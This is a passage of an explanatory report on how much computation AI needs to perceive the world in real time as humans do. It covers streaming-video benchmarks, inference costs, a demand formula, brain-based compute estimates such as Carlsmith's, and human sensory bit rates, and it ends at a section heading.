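# How much computation AI needs to perceive and interpret the world as humans do, and how long the demand will last

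## What is being estimated

Machine perception is the part of AI that turns camera images, sound and other sensor readings into information a machine can act on. Engineers build it into robots, cars, smart glasses and home devices. Much of the recent work relies on large neural networks like those behind chatbots, which require a great deal of computation. Researchers have not settled how much computation a machine would need to follow its surroundings as a person does, and published estimates differ by factors of thousands or more.

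The debate involves two claims, that perceiving the world as humans do takes a great deal of computation and that demand for this computation will stay high for a long time. The newsletter writer mithils3 makes both in *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, estimating that Google's entire fleet of computers could process the eyesight of only about 650 people and arguing that a surplus of computing can never last because AI will keep finding new uses for it. Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA sells most of the chips used for AI, made a milder claim in January 2026. He said that AI systems now run constantly, rather than mainly during training, and are spreading into vehicles, factories and consumer devices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NVIDIA Unveils New AI Systems as Computing Demand Surges* (2026). Some estimates of the computation needed are lower. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements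 for AGI* puts the upper bound for human-level AI at 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly what one gaming graphics card delivers.

### What "as humans do" means

In this report, a system perceives as humans do if it takes in its surroundings continuously and in real time, combines several senses, copes with unfamiliar places, and remembers what it has taken in.

*MOSS-Video-Preview* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time models from streaming ones. A streaming model accepts video frames as they arrive but stops taking in new ones while it composes a reply, so any correction comes one reply late. A real-time model keeps taking in frames while it answers. It also needs an explicit way to stay silent, or it will describe the same static scene over and over. Finally, it must process video at least as fast as the video arrives. *Foresight* (2026) measures this with a real-time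 factor, the seconds of computing per second of video, which must not exceed one. StreamAgent, a system for answering questions about live video, scored 2.13 with one underlying model and 2.70 with another on an NVIDIA GH200 chip, so it fell steadily further behind the video.

Delay can make an AI model fail tasks it could otherwise complete. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 web and game tasks in which the situation changes while the model computes. When the researchers paused the tasks during computation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of them. Without the pauses, the same models at the same settings completed 14% and 24%, respectively.

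The other conditions are just as demanding. *StreamArena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 243 videos averaging 89 minutes. On questions about what was happening at that moment in the video, one large model answered 4.2% correctly from a transcript of the speech, 26.8% from images and 32.4% from both together. Video tests do not cover touch and balance, which a robot also needs. The best evidence on unfamiliar places comes from physical trials. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran robots at 124 real sites, including homes, food courts and factories, and none of the eight AI systems tested could complete open-ended tasks reliably.

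The human standard for memory is lower than one might expect. When Zhang and colleagues asked about earlier parts of a video, people answered 80.7% of questions correctly if they could rewatch it and 63.4% if they could not. A machine could therefore match a person without remembering everything, which matters a good deal for how much computation it needs.

No agreed test measures all of this together. Zhang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly assess these abilities in isolation. Their own benchmark is broader, but it uses YouTube videos and does not involve a body. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) describes a similar split, in which spatial reasoning tests use fixed images or finished recordings and streaming video tests ask about events. Most streaming tests also use a single continuous video, as *APM-Bench* (2026) points out, but an assistant in daily use needs memory that survives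 interruptions. Lighting, camera position and the placement of objects all change the results of physical trials, which Nguyen and colleagues call "difficult to standardize".

Human performance is not a uniform standard either. On Tang and colleagues' games, humans succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best AI succeeded 31.7% of the time. On the web tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 52.2%, while humans, who had to work out unfamiliar rules against the clock, reached 7.3%. On StreamArena's questions about the present moment, people scored 91.8% and the best model scored 51.3%, taking 87 seconds on average to answer.

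Without a test, nobody can say how large a model must be or how detailed a video feed it needs. Each estimator has to assume both, and a good part of the disagreement between estimates comes from these assumptions.

### Operations and precision

Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are performed per second. The two are easy to confuse, but comparing a total with a rate is meaningless.

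A second source of confusion is precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster with shorter, coarser numbers. NVIDIA rates its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, at 360 petaFLOP/s (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations) with 16-bit numbers (FP16) and 720 with 8-bit numbers (FP8). For 4-bit numbers (FP4), it lists both 1,440 and 1,080. The speed quoted for the same rack can therefore vary by up to a factor of four, depending on which figure an author uses.

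### Training, inference and tokens

A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Training finds good values for them, and inference runs the finished model. Inference needs only a forward pass, from input to output, as the chip start-up MatX explains in *Lifetime LLM cost*. Training adds a backward pass that works out how each weight should change. A developer trains a given version of a model once, while users run it for as long as it stays in service. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, observes that the total cost of inference for language models has grown to match, and in some cases exceed, the initial cost of training.

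Models process their input in tokens, which can be fragments of words, patches of images or segments of sound. The rate at which cameras and microphones produce tokens is a large subject of its own.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores a record of each one, made up of lists of numbers called keys and values, in the KV cache. In decode, it produces output tokens one at a time, reading the cache at each step instead of processing the whole input again.

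Different parts of the hardware limit the speed of prefill and decode. The Belgian research institute imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains this by how many operations a chip performs on each byte it fetches from memory. Prefill applies each weight it fetches to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits it, whereas decode fetches all the weights again for each new token, so memory speed limits it. The research group Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Fetching the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Prefill does this once for an 8,000-token input, but writing 1,000 tokens of output requires doing it 1,000 times.

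### What one token costs

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it sends each token through only a small part of the network. It has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. The model needs enough memory to hold all of them, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active ones.

Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition. To this the model adds attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. Epoch AI's formula for both is:

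operations per token ≈ 2 × N + 2 × (k + v) × C × H × L

N is the number of active parameters, and C is the number of earlier tokens in the cache. H is the number of attention heads (parallel units that each look back at earlier tokens separately), and L is the number of layers. k and v are the lengths of each head's key and value.

A small model with 8 billion active parameters, 32 layers, 32 heads, and keys and values of length 128 needs 16 billion operations per token to apply its weights, whatever the context length. With 1,000 earlier tokens in the cache, attention adds about half a billion operations, a negligible amount. With 100,000, it adds 52 billion, more than three times as many as the weights need. The two are equal at roughly 30,500 cached tokens. The rule of "two operations per active parameter" is therefore a good estimate for short contexts, but it is too low for long ones.

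Chips also run slower than their ratings. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Dividing a FLOP count by a chip's rated speed therefore gives a lower bound on the hardware needed.

### The demand identity

The computation needed to keep a population of perceiving machines running is a product:

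running demand (FLOP/s) = machines in use × tokens per second per machine × operations per token

"In use" means switched on and processing at that moment. The product excludes training, because a developer does that work once per model, however many machines then run the model.

As an invented example, suppose 10 million machines each take in 1,000 tokens per second and each token requires 100 billion operations. Running demand is then 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would occupy about 1,400 GB300 racks at their full FP8 rating, or about 2,100 at 65% of it. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, also an invented figure, would use as much computation as a little over one day of this demand.

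| Invented case | Machines in use | Tokens per second | Operations per token | Running demand (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 1,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²¹ |
| More detailed video | 10 million | 10,000 | 10¹¹ | 10²² |
| Smaller model | 10 million | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Every factor ten times higher | 100 million | 10,000 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| Every factor ten times lower | 1 million | 100 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

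An error in any one factor changes the total by the same proportion. If all three factors are off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the total is off by a factor of a thousand, and the highest and lowest cases in the table differ by a factor of a million. Independent errors would partly cancel, so three typical tenfold errors would combine to roughly fiftyfold. But the errors may not be independent, because machines that have to cope with unfamiliar places may need both a richer video feed and a larger model, and cheaper perception would put more machines into use.

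Leaving a factor out distorts an estimate as much as getting it wrong. mithils3 multiplies the number of machines by tokens per second and compares the result with the number of tokens that AI providers process today. This treats a token processed by a small model as equal to one processed by a trillion-parameter model, although the larger model may do a hundred times as much arithmetic per token.

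Errors of this size matter less for estimating how long demand will last. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows about 3.4 times a year. At that pace, a tenfold error in estimated demand moves the date at which supply catches up by just under two years, and the millionfold spread in the table moves it by about eleven. The larger uncertainty is then whether the growth rates hold.

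### Why an always-on system differs from a chatbot

A chatbot runs only when someone sends it a request. According to usage data that Epoch AI cites, the average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, so someone who sends twenty a day causes a model to process about 136,000 tokens. Glasses that took in a modest 250 tokens of video per second for sixteen hours a day and made a ten-word remark once a minute would process over 14 million tokens a day, with more than a thousand times as much input as output.

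Most of the time therefore goes to prefill, the step in which the model processes its input. *V-Rex* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that frames from a live camera arrive one after another, so the system must repeat prefill for each frame instead of processing them all in one large batch. The paper models a typical session of 26 frames, a 25-token question and a 39-token answer. With 80,000 tokens already in the cache, prefill took 83% of the total time. *Speak While Watching* (2026) expresses the same point as the ratio of perception time to text-generation time. When that ratio is well above one, generating text faster barely reduces the total time.

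The KV cache keeps this manageable at first, since only the newest frame needs computing at each step (*Harnessing Streaming Video in the Wild*, 2026). But the cache grows with every frame. At 250 tokens per second, the small model above reaches its 30,500-token crossover in two minutes. After an hour the cache would hold 900,000 tokens, and attention would take about thirty times as many operations as the weights. The cache would also need a lot of storage. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, generates about 500 kilobytes of cache per token, according to *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026), which would come to 450 gigabytes an hour. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache to about 35 kilobytes per token and would still fill some 30 gigabytes an hour. Every practical always-on system has to discard, summarise or set aside most of its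 past, and the choice of method can change the operations per token more than the size of the model does.

If the older cache is moved out of the chip's own memory, the system has to select and fetch the stored entries it needs, which took 74% of the prefill time in Kim and colleagues' analysis. Because this happened even in prefill, the stage that arithmetic normally limits, a FLOP count can understate the hardware that a long-running observer needs.

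A system that says little may still generate a lot of text that nobody hears. For each short clip, the full version of StreamAgent makes plans, scores them and decides whether to speak. *Foresight* reports that switching off those steps, while keeping the captions and answers, cut computation to 26% of the full version's and lowered the real-time factor to 0.58, which is faster than the video plays. Reading the input therefore accounts for most of an always-on system's computation only if the system deliberates little.

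## Estimates from the human brain

The human brain follows its surroundings all day on about 20 watts. It is the only known system that perceives as humans do, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match it. In the demand identity, this single estimate replaces tokens per second and operations per token, which avoids assumptions about cameras or model sizes.

The most detailed estimate is from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number.

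He compares estimating from the brain to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one across the same river. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. A brain estimate likewise gives an amount of computation that would be enough, but not the minimum needed. It also covers language, planning and movement, so a machine that only watched and listened might need less.

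### Modelling the brain's mechanisms

Neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and at each one it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's mechanistic method counts the arithmetic needed to imitate this signalling. It assumes that events inside a cell affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends, so a model can omit any internal detail that doesn't affect those signals.

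The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. The simplest model uses one FLOP per arrival, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's total. Allowing up to 100 FLOP per arrival, to account for more complicated synapses, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

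A model must also work out when each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with a very simple rule, and about a million with detailed equations for the currents through the cell's membrane. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed for learning, in which synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, falls within the same range, though he calls it one of the largest uncertainties. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little, mainly because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

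The result depends heavily on counting spikes. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith notes that many earlier estimates assumed higher firing rates. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten spikes a second and got 10¹⁶ operations per second. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, even one FLOP per update would require between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron. Their network needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which implies 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because a smaller network might be able to reproduce the same output.

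Other evidence suggests that the method overestimates the computation needed. An engineer who did not understand NVIDIA's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, might budget one FLOP for every transistor at every tick of its clock. The estimate would be 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip delivers. Estimates based on neurons may be too high in the same way, because neurons are noisy and large groups of them seem to represent the same few quantities. One study that Carlsmith cites found that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions. He finds the arguments for smaller budgets more convincing than those for larger ones.

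Nobody can yet settle by experiment which biological details a brain simulation needs. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 Carlsmith could find no simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that models have since reproduced specific worm behaviours, but that researchers still don't know which biological details matter.

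### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The estimator measures how much computation the computer needs for that job, then multiplies by how much larger the whole brain is than that part. Estimators usually start with vision, so this method is most directly relevant to machine perception.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, describes it, about a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting on edges or motion in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

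retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

whole brain: 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec was estimating the power of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic human behaviour. He counted instructions, which correspond only loosely to FLOPs. His total happens to equal the upper bound in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*.

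The weakest step is multiplying the retina figure by 100,000. Moravec had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He later preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are built too differently to compare by volume, and preferred neuron counts. Carlsmith tried mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got multipliers from 10³ to 10⁶. With Moravec's retina figure, those multipliers give between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain.

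Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to changes in light. More recent neural networks have been trained to predict the spikes that retinal cells produce in response to natural images. Carlsmith estimated that a network trained on salamander cells needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s per output cell, and one trained on primate cells about 10⁸. For a million cells, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

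Carlsmith treats these high figures as weak evidence. The salamander network would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict 2,500 cells from a black-and-white image 50 pixels square. A network that recognises objects in colour images 224 pixels square can process ten of them a second using half as much computation. Predicting a cell's exact spikes may take more computation than extracting the information they carry. A robot needs only the information, so Moravec's approach is more relevant here, even though his list of what the retina does was incomplete.

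### Scaling up from image recognition

Carlsmith also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. He started with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five labels include the correct one about 95% of the time, which is roughly human accuracy. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

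Carlsmith then increased the network's computation to make up for the ways it falls short of people, such as coping badly with unfamiliar kinds of photograph. In the middle case, a hundredfold increase brings it to 10¹² FLOP/s. He also divided that figure by the fraction of the brain that does the equivalent work. He puts the visual cortex at 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and supposes that 1% of its capacity is used for recognition, so the fraction is 0.01% to 0.1%. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

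| Case | Increase in network cost | Share of the brain doing the work | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | 0.1% to 1% | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 100 times | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1,000 times | 0.003% to 0.03% | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". The tenfold increase comes from comparing the number of fibres in the optic nerve with the number of values in the network's input. The hundredfold increase is roughly how much more computation a larger network uses to perform better on real-world photographs. The thousandfold increase is a guess. He also doubts that the share of the brain is a meaningful quantity, and compares estimating it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

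An informal online post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, applied the same idea to a newer network, CoAtNet-7, which uses 2.6 × 10¹² FLOP per image. The post matched it to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, which has about 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. At ten images a second, scaled up 307 times to cover the whole brain, the estimate came to 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. This seems to agree with Carlsmith's middle case, but the same formula with EfficientNet-B2 would give about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, lower by a factor of 2,600, and nobody knows which network matches what the primary visual cortex does.

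The post's author realised only after collecting most of the data that the visual cortex does much more than recognise still images. The eye makes quick jumps, called saccades, and the brain has to stitch the blurred fragments into one scene. The brain also builds something like a three-dimensional model, follows motion and keeps track of objects that have passed out of sight (object permanence). The eye has about 120 million rods, its most numerous light-sensitive cells, while the network's input had a quarter of a million pixels.

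Recordings from animals support the objection. Carlsmith describes experiments in which activity in a mouse's primary visual cortex depended on the mouse's movements and on where it believed it was in a virtual maze. Other researchers recorded 307 neurons in the same area in monkeys, and the image the monkeys were shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons.

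If recognising objects takes up a smaller share of the visual cortex than assumed, the estimate for the whole brain rises. The additional abilities also take a lot of computation on computers. EfficientDet-D7, a network that finds and locates several objects in one image, uses 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith's hundredfold and thousandfold increases may already cover some of this, but he chose them with still images in mind. Estimates from image recognition are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. On the other hand, human sight is less detailed than it feels, since people see neither sharply nor in colour at the edge of their field of view.

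Estimates from hearing are lower. Carlsmith reports two, without having checked them. The engineer Eric Drexler started from a speech recogniser that used 10⁹ FLOP/s and calculated 10¹² FLOP/s for the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from software that locates sounds and calculated 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Transcribing one clear voice is a small part of hearing, just as labelling a photograph is a small part of sight.

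### Energy and communication

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain uses 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits. A computer using as much power as the brain would therefore be limited to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Real multiplier circuits erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

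This limit applies to the brain only if the brain computes in a similar way, because in principle a system can do complicated calculations while erasing hardly any bits, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Carlsmith finds it more persuasive that the brain wastes energy. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the energy that Landauer's principle requires for erasing one bit. The brain also uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, the cell's energy supply, per second. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would limit it to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

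The communication method compares how fast information moves in brains and in computers. Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ across longer distances. The V100 chip moves about 10¹² bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips. If evolution balanced communication and computation much as chip designers do, the brain would need no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

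AI Impacts, a research group, used a benchmark that measures how fast a computer can trace links through a large network. By treating spikes as traced links, it estimated that the brain traces 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links a second. Supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link traced per second, so the brain would be equivalent to a computer with 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and accounting for memory widens the gap. If each synapse stores about a byte, holding all that data would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, whose combined speed would be at least 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail and gives them little weight.

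### Carlsmith's conclusion and later estimates

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match what the human brain can do, given the right software, which he warns could be very hard to produce. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus. He also warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower figures.

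Later work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, notes a hundredfold spread, and treats the number as a convenient unit rather than a claim that such a computer would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) models the brain as a computer and gets much higher figures, 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in one calculation and 6.2 × 10¹⁸ in another. It counts operations on 64-bit numbers, so its figures are not comparable with ratings for AI chips. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) lists the brain at 10¹⁸ in a table of computing hardware.

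Some of the highest estimates are for emulating the brain, which means reproducing its internal workings as well as its behaviour. The computation required rises steeply with the level of detail. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole groups of neurons and 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. A robot does not need either model to recognise a cup. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that even for emulation, the main hardware obstacles at the scale of a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips. FLOP/s may therefore no longer be the most useful unit for comparing brains with computers.

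### A lifetime of training

Carlsmith's number also gives a rough figure for training. By the age of about 32, a person has lived for 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout, then:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The largest AI training runs have already exceeded this. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. A five-year-old, who already recognises objects and can find the way around a house, has lived for only 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, which lowers the central figure to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the image network CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and multiplying that by the same 307 as before gives a larger total of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

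A sum of the brain's computation over one lifetime leaves out evolution, which took hundreds of millions of years to shape the eyes, brain layout and learning rules that a newborn starts with.

The usual reply is that evolution can pass on little information. The human genome has about three billion letters and can hold at most about a gigabyte. At a byte per synapse, an adult brain stores 100,000 to a million gigabytes, so the genome cannot contain the finished connections. It can specify a general layout, some instincts and a way of learning, but experience must supply the rest. In AI terms, evolution supplied the network's design and training method, and the lifetime was the training run.

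This reply is sound but incomplete, because even a compact design can take a great deal of computation to find. AI developers search for designs through failed experiments and earlier models, and the total for the final run leaves out the computation these use. The 10²⁴ FLOP figure is thus an estimate of what training would take for a developer who already had a learning method as good as the brain's.

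### A robot computer beside the brain

Jetson Thor is a computer module that NVIDIA sells for use inside robots. Its larger version, the T5000, draws between 40 and 130 watts and has a headline rating of 2,070 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10¹² operations), about twice Carlsmith's figure. That rating is for 4-bit numbers with "sparse" calculation, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) lists the other ratings. The 16-bit figure below is half the sparse one, in line with the rest of the list.

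| Jetson T5000 rating | TeraFLOP/s | Compared with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 2,070 | about twice |
| 4-bit, dense | 1,035 | about equal |
| 8-bit, dense | 517 | about half |
| 16-bit, dense | about 259 | about a quarter |

The last comparison best matches Carlsmith's own, because his reference chip, the V100, is rated at 125 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit numbers, according to *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*. There is also a case for lower precision, since one study estimated that a synapse stores at least about 4.7 bits. At either precision, a module small enough to fit inside a robot is within a factor of about four of Carlsmith's best guess.

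The module uses up to 130 watts, compared with about 20 for the brain. At its dense 8-bit rating and full power, it performs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about twelve times as many. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain would be over a thousand times more efficient than the module, and at the bottom, the module would be about eight times more efficient than the brain. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the FLOP/s estimate, because the brain's energy use is fairly well known.

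The gap in memory is much larger. The T5000 has 128 gigabytes, and the brain has roughly 800 to 8,000 times as much if each synapse stores one byte.

### Why reaching the number has not produced human perception

Computers passed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s long ago. In 2020, ten V100 GPUs could reach that speed for about $100,000, and one of today's GB300 racks is several hundred times as fast. Yet the best model still scored far below people on StreamArena's questions about the present moment in a video.

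Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the right software exists, and the brain gives little indication of how to write it. Training is the only known way to produce such software, and the result depends on the data and the learning method as well as the number of operations. A child learns by moving about, handling things and choosing where to look, while image networks learn from collections of photographs.

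His estimate also assumes that memory and communication never slow the processor. Memory often does slow always-on systems, so a chip processes live video at less than its rated speed.

The brain and a chip also use their operations differently. Carlsmith counts an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which at his firing rates happens once every one to ten seconds. An ordinary neural network applies all its active weights to every token. A network with one weight per synapse that applied every weight ten times a second, at two operations each, would need 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At one FLOP per spike arrival, the estimate for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A computer can match the brain's estimated rate and still fall well short of its perception if it uses many of its operations on connections that would be silent in a brain.

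## How much sensory data a machine has to process

Of the three factors in the demand identity, tokens per second is the one estimators can choose most freely. The two settings compared below, one from a commercial product and one from a published estimate, differ by a factor of 7,200. The human senses are a rough standard for judging them, although neuroscientists measure the senses in bits and AI developers count tokens.

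### What people take in and what they use

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second, while human behaviour uses about 10 bits per second. They suggest this ratio, a hundred million to one, may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

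To get the lower figure, the two neuroscientists worked out how many actions a person could have chosen in a given time, and how predictable the choice was. An advanced typist makes ten keystrokes a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. How hard the typist presses a key doesn't change the text, so it counts as noise.

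Slow finger movements do not explain the result. Blindfolded speedcubing separates perception from movement, because competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 yes-or-no questions, or 65 bits, which gives a rate of about 12 bits a second. Memorising the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds gives about 18 bits a second. Rates across the surveyed tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects.

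The higher figure comes from measurements of single cells. Researchers show a cell the same stimulus many times, treat the variation between its responses as noise, and calculate how much information the rest of the signal can carry. A cone, the type of light-sensitive cell that people use for daylight and colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has about 6 million of them:

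6,000,000 cones × 270 bits per second ≈ 1.6 × 10⁹ bits per second

The brain receives much less data than this, because the retina first removes at least nine-tenths of it. Strong stimuli can make the million or so nerve fibres leaving each eye fire at an average of 50 spikes a second, and each spike carries about two bits, so the optic nerve carries at most about 10⁸ bits a second. David Marr, who helped found the computational study of vision, estimated only 10⁷ bits a second. He assumed 10 spikes a second, for ordinary viewing, and his total implies one bit per spike. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) repeats his estimate.

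The main dispute is about what the 10-bit estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, uses the same Rubik's cube to explain the omission. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn a few times a second. Each turn also takes precise finger placement, grip and correction by touch, but none of this adds to the count because it all serves one choice. Jiang also notes that every measurement passes through a human body, so thought inside the brain could be faster.

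The result also depends on how researchers encode the task. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* puts reading at about 190 bits a second, counting eight bits for every character, while Zheng and Meister's survey puts it at 28 to 45 bits a second. These differences are tiny compared with a ratio of a hundred million.

Another objection is that people absorb much visual detail without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister respond by citing an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised. If the kittens' brains had perfectly learned that edges in their world lay within 20 degrees of vertical, they would have gained only about two bits. This estimate covers one kind of learning, and other kinds could take in more.

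The 10-bit figure describes the result of perception and is a poor guide to the work a machine must do to reach it. Zheng and Meister propose helping blind people with a computer that describes the scene aloud, instead of an eye implant that sends raw images. The listener would receive only a few bits a second, but the computer would still have to analyse the video to decide what to mention. A robot must also process the signals needed for balance and grip, which the 10-bit figure omits.

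mithils3 makes a similar point, treating the 10 bits as the brain's output and the 10⁹ as the input a machine would have to process. The input figure is too high for that purpose, however. It measures what the cones can transmit, and the optic nerve passes on a tenth of that or less. The retina does its filtering with far simpler circuits than the rest of the visual system, and a camera could have an equally cheap first stage.

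### How video becomes tokens

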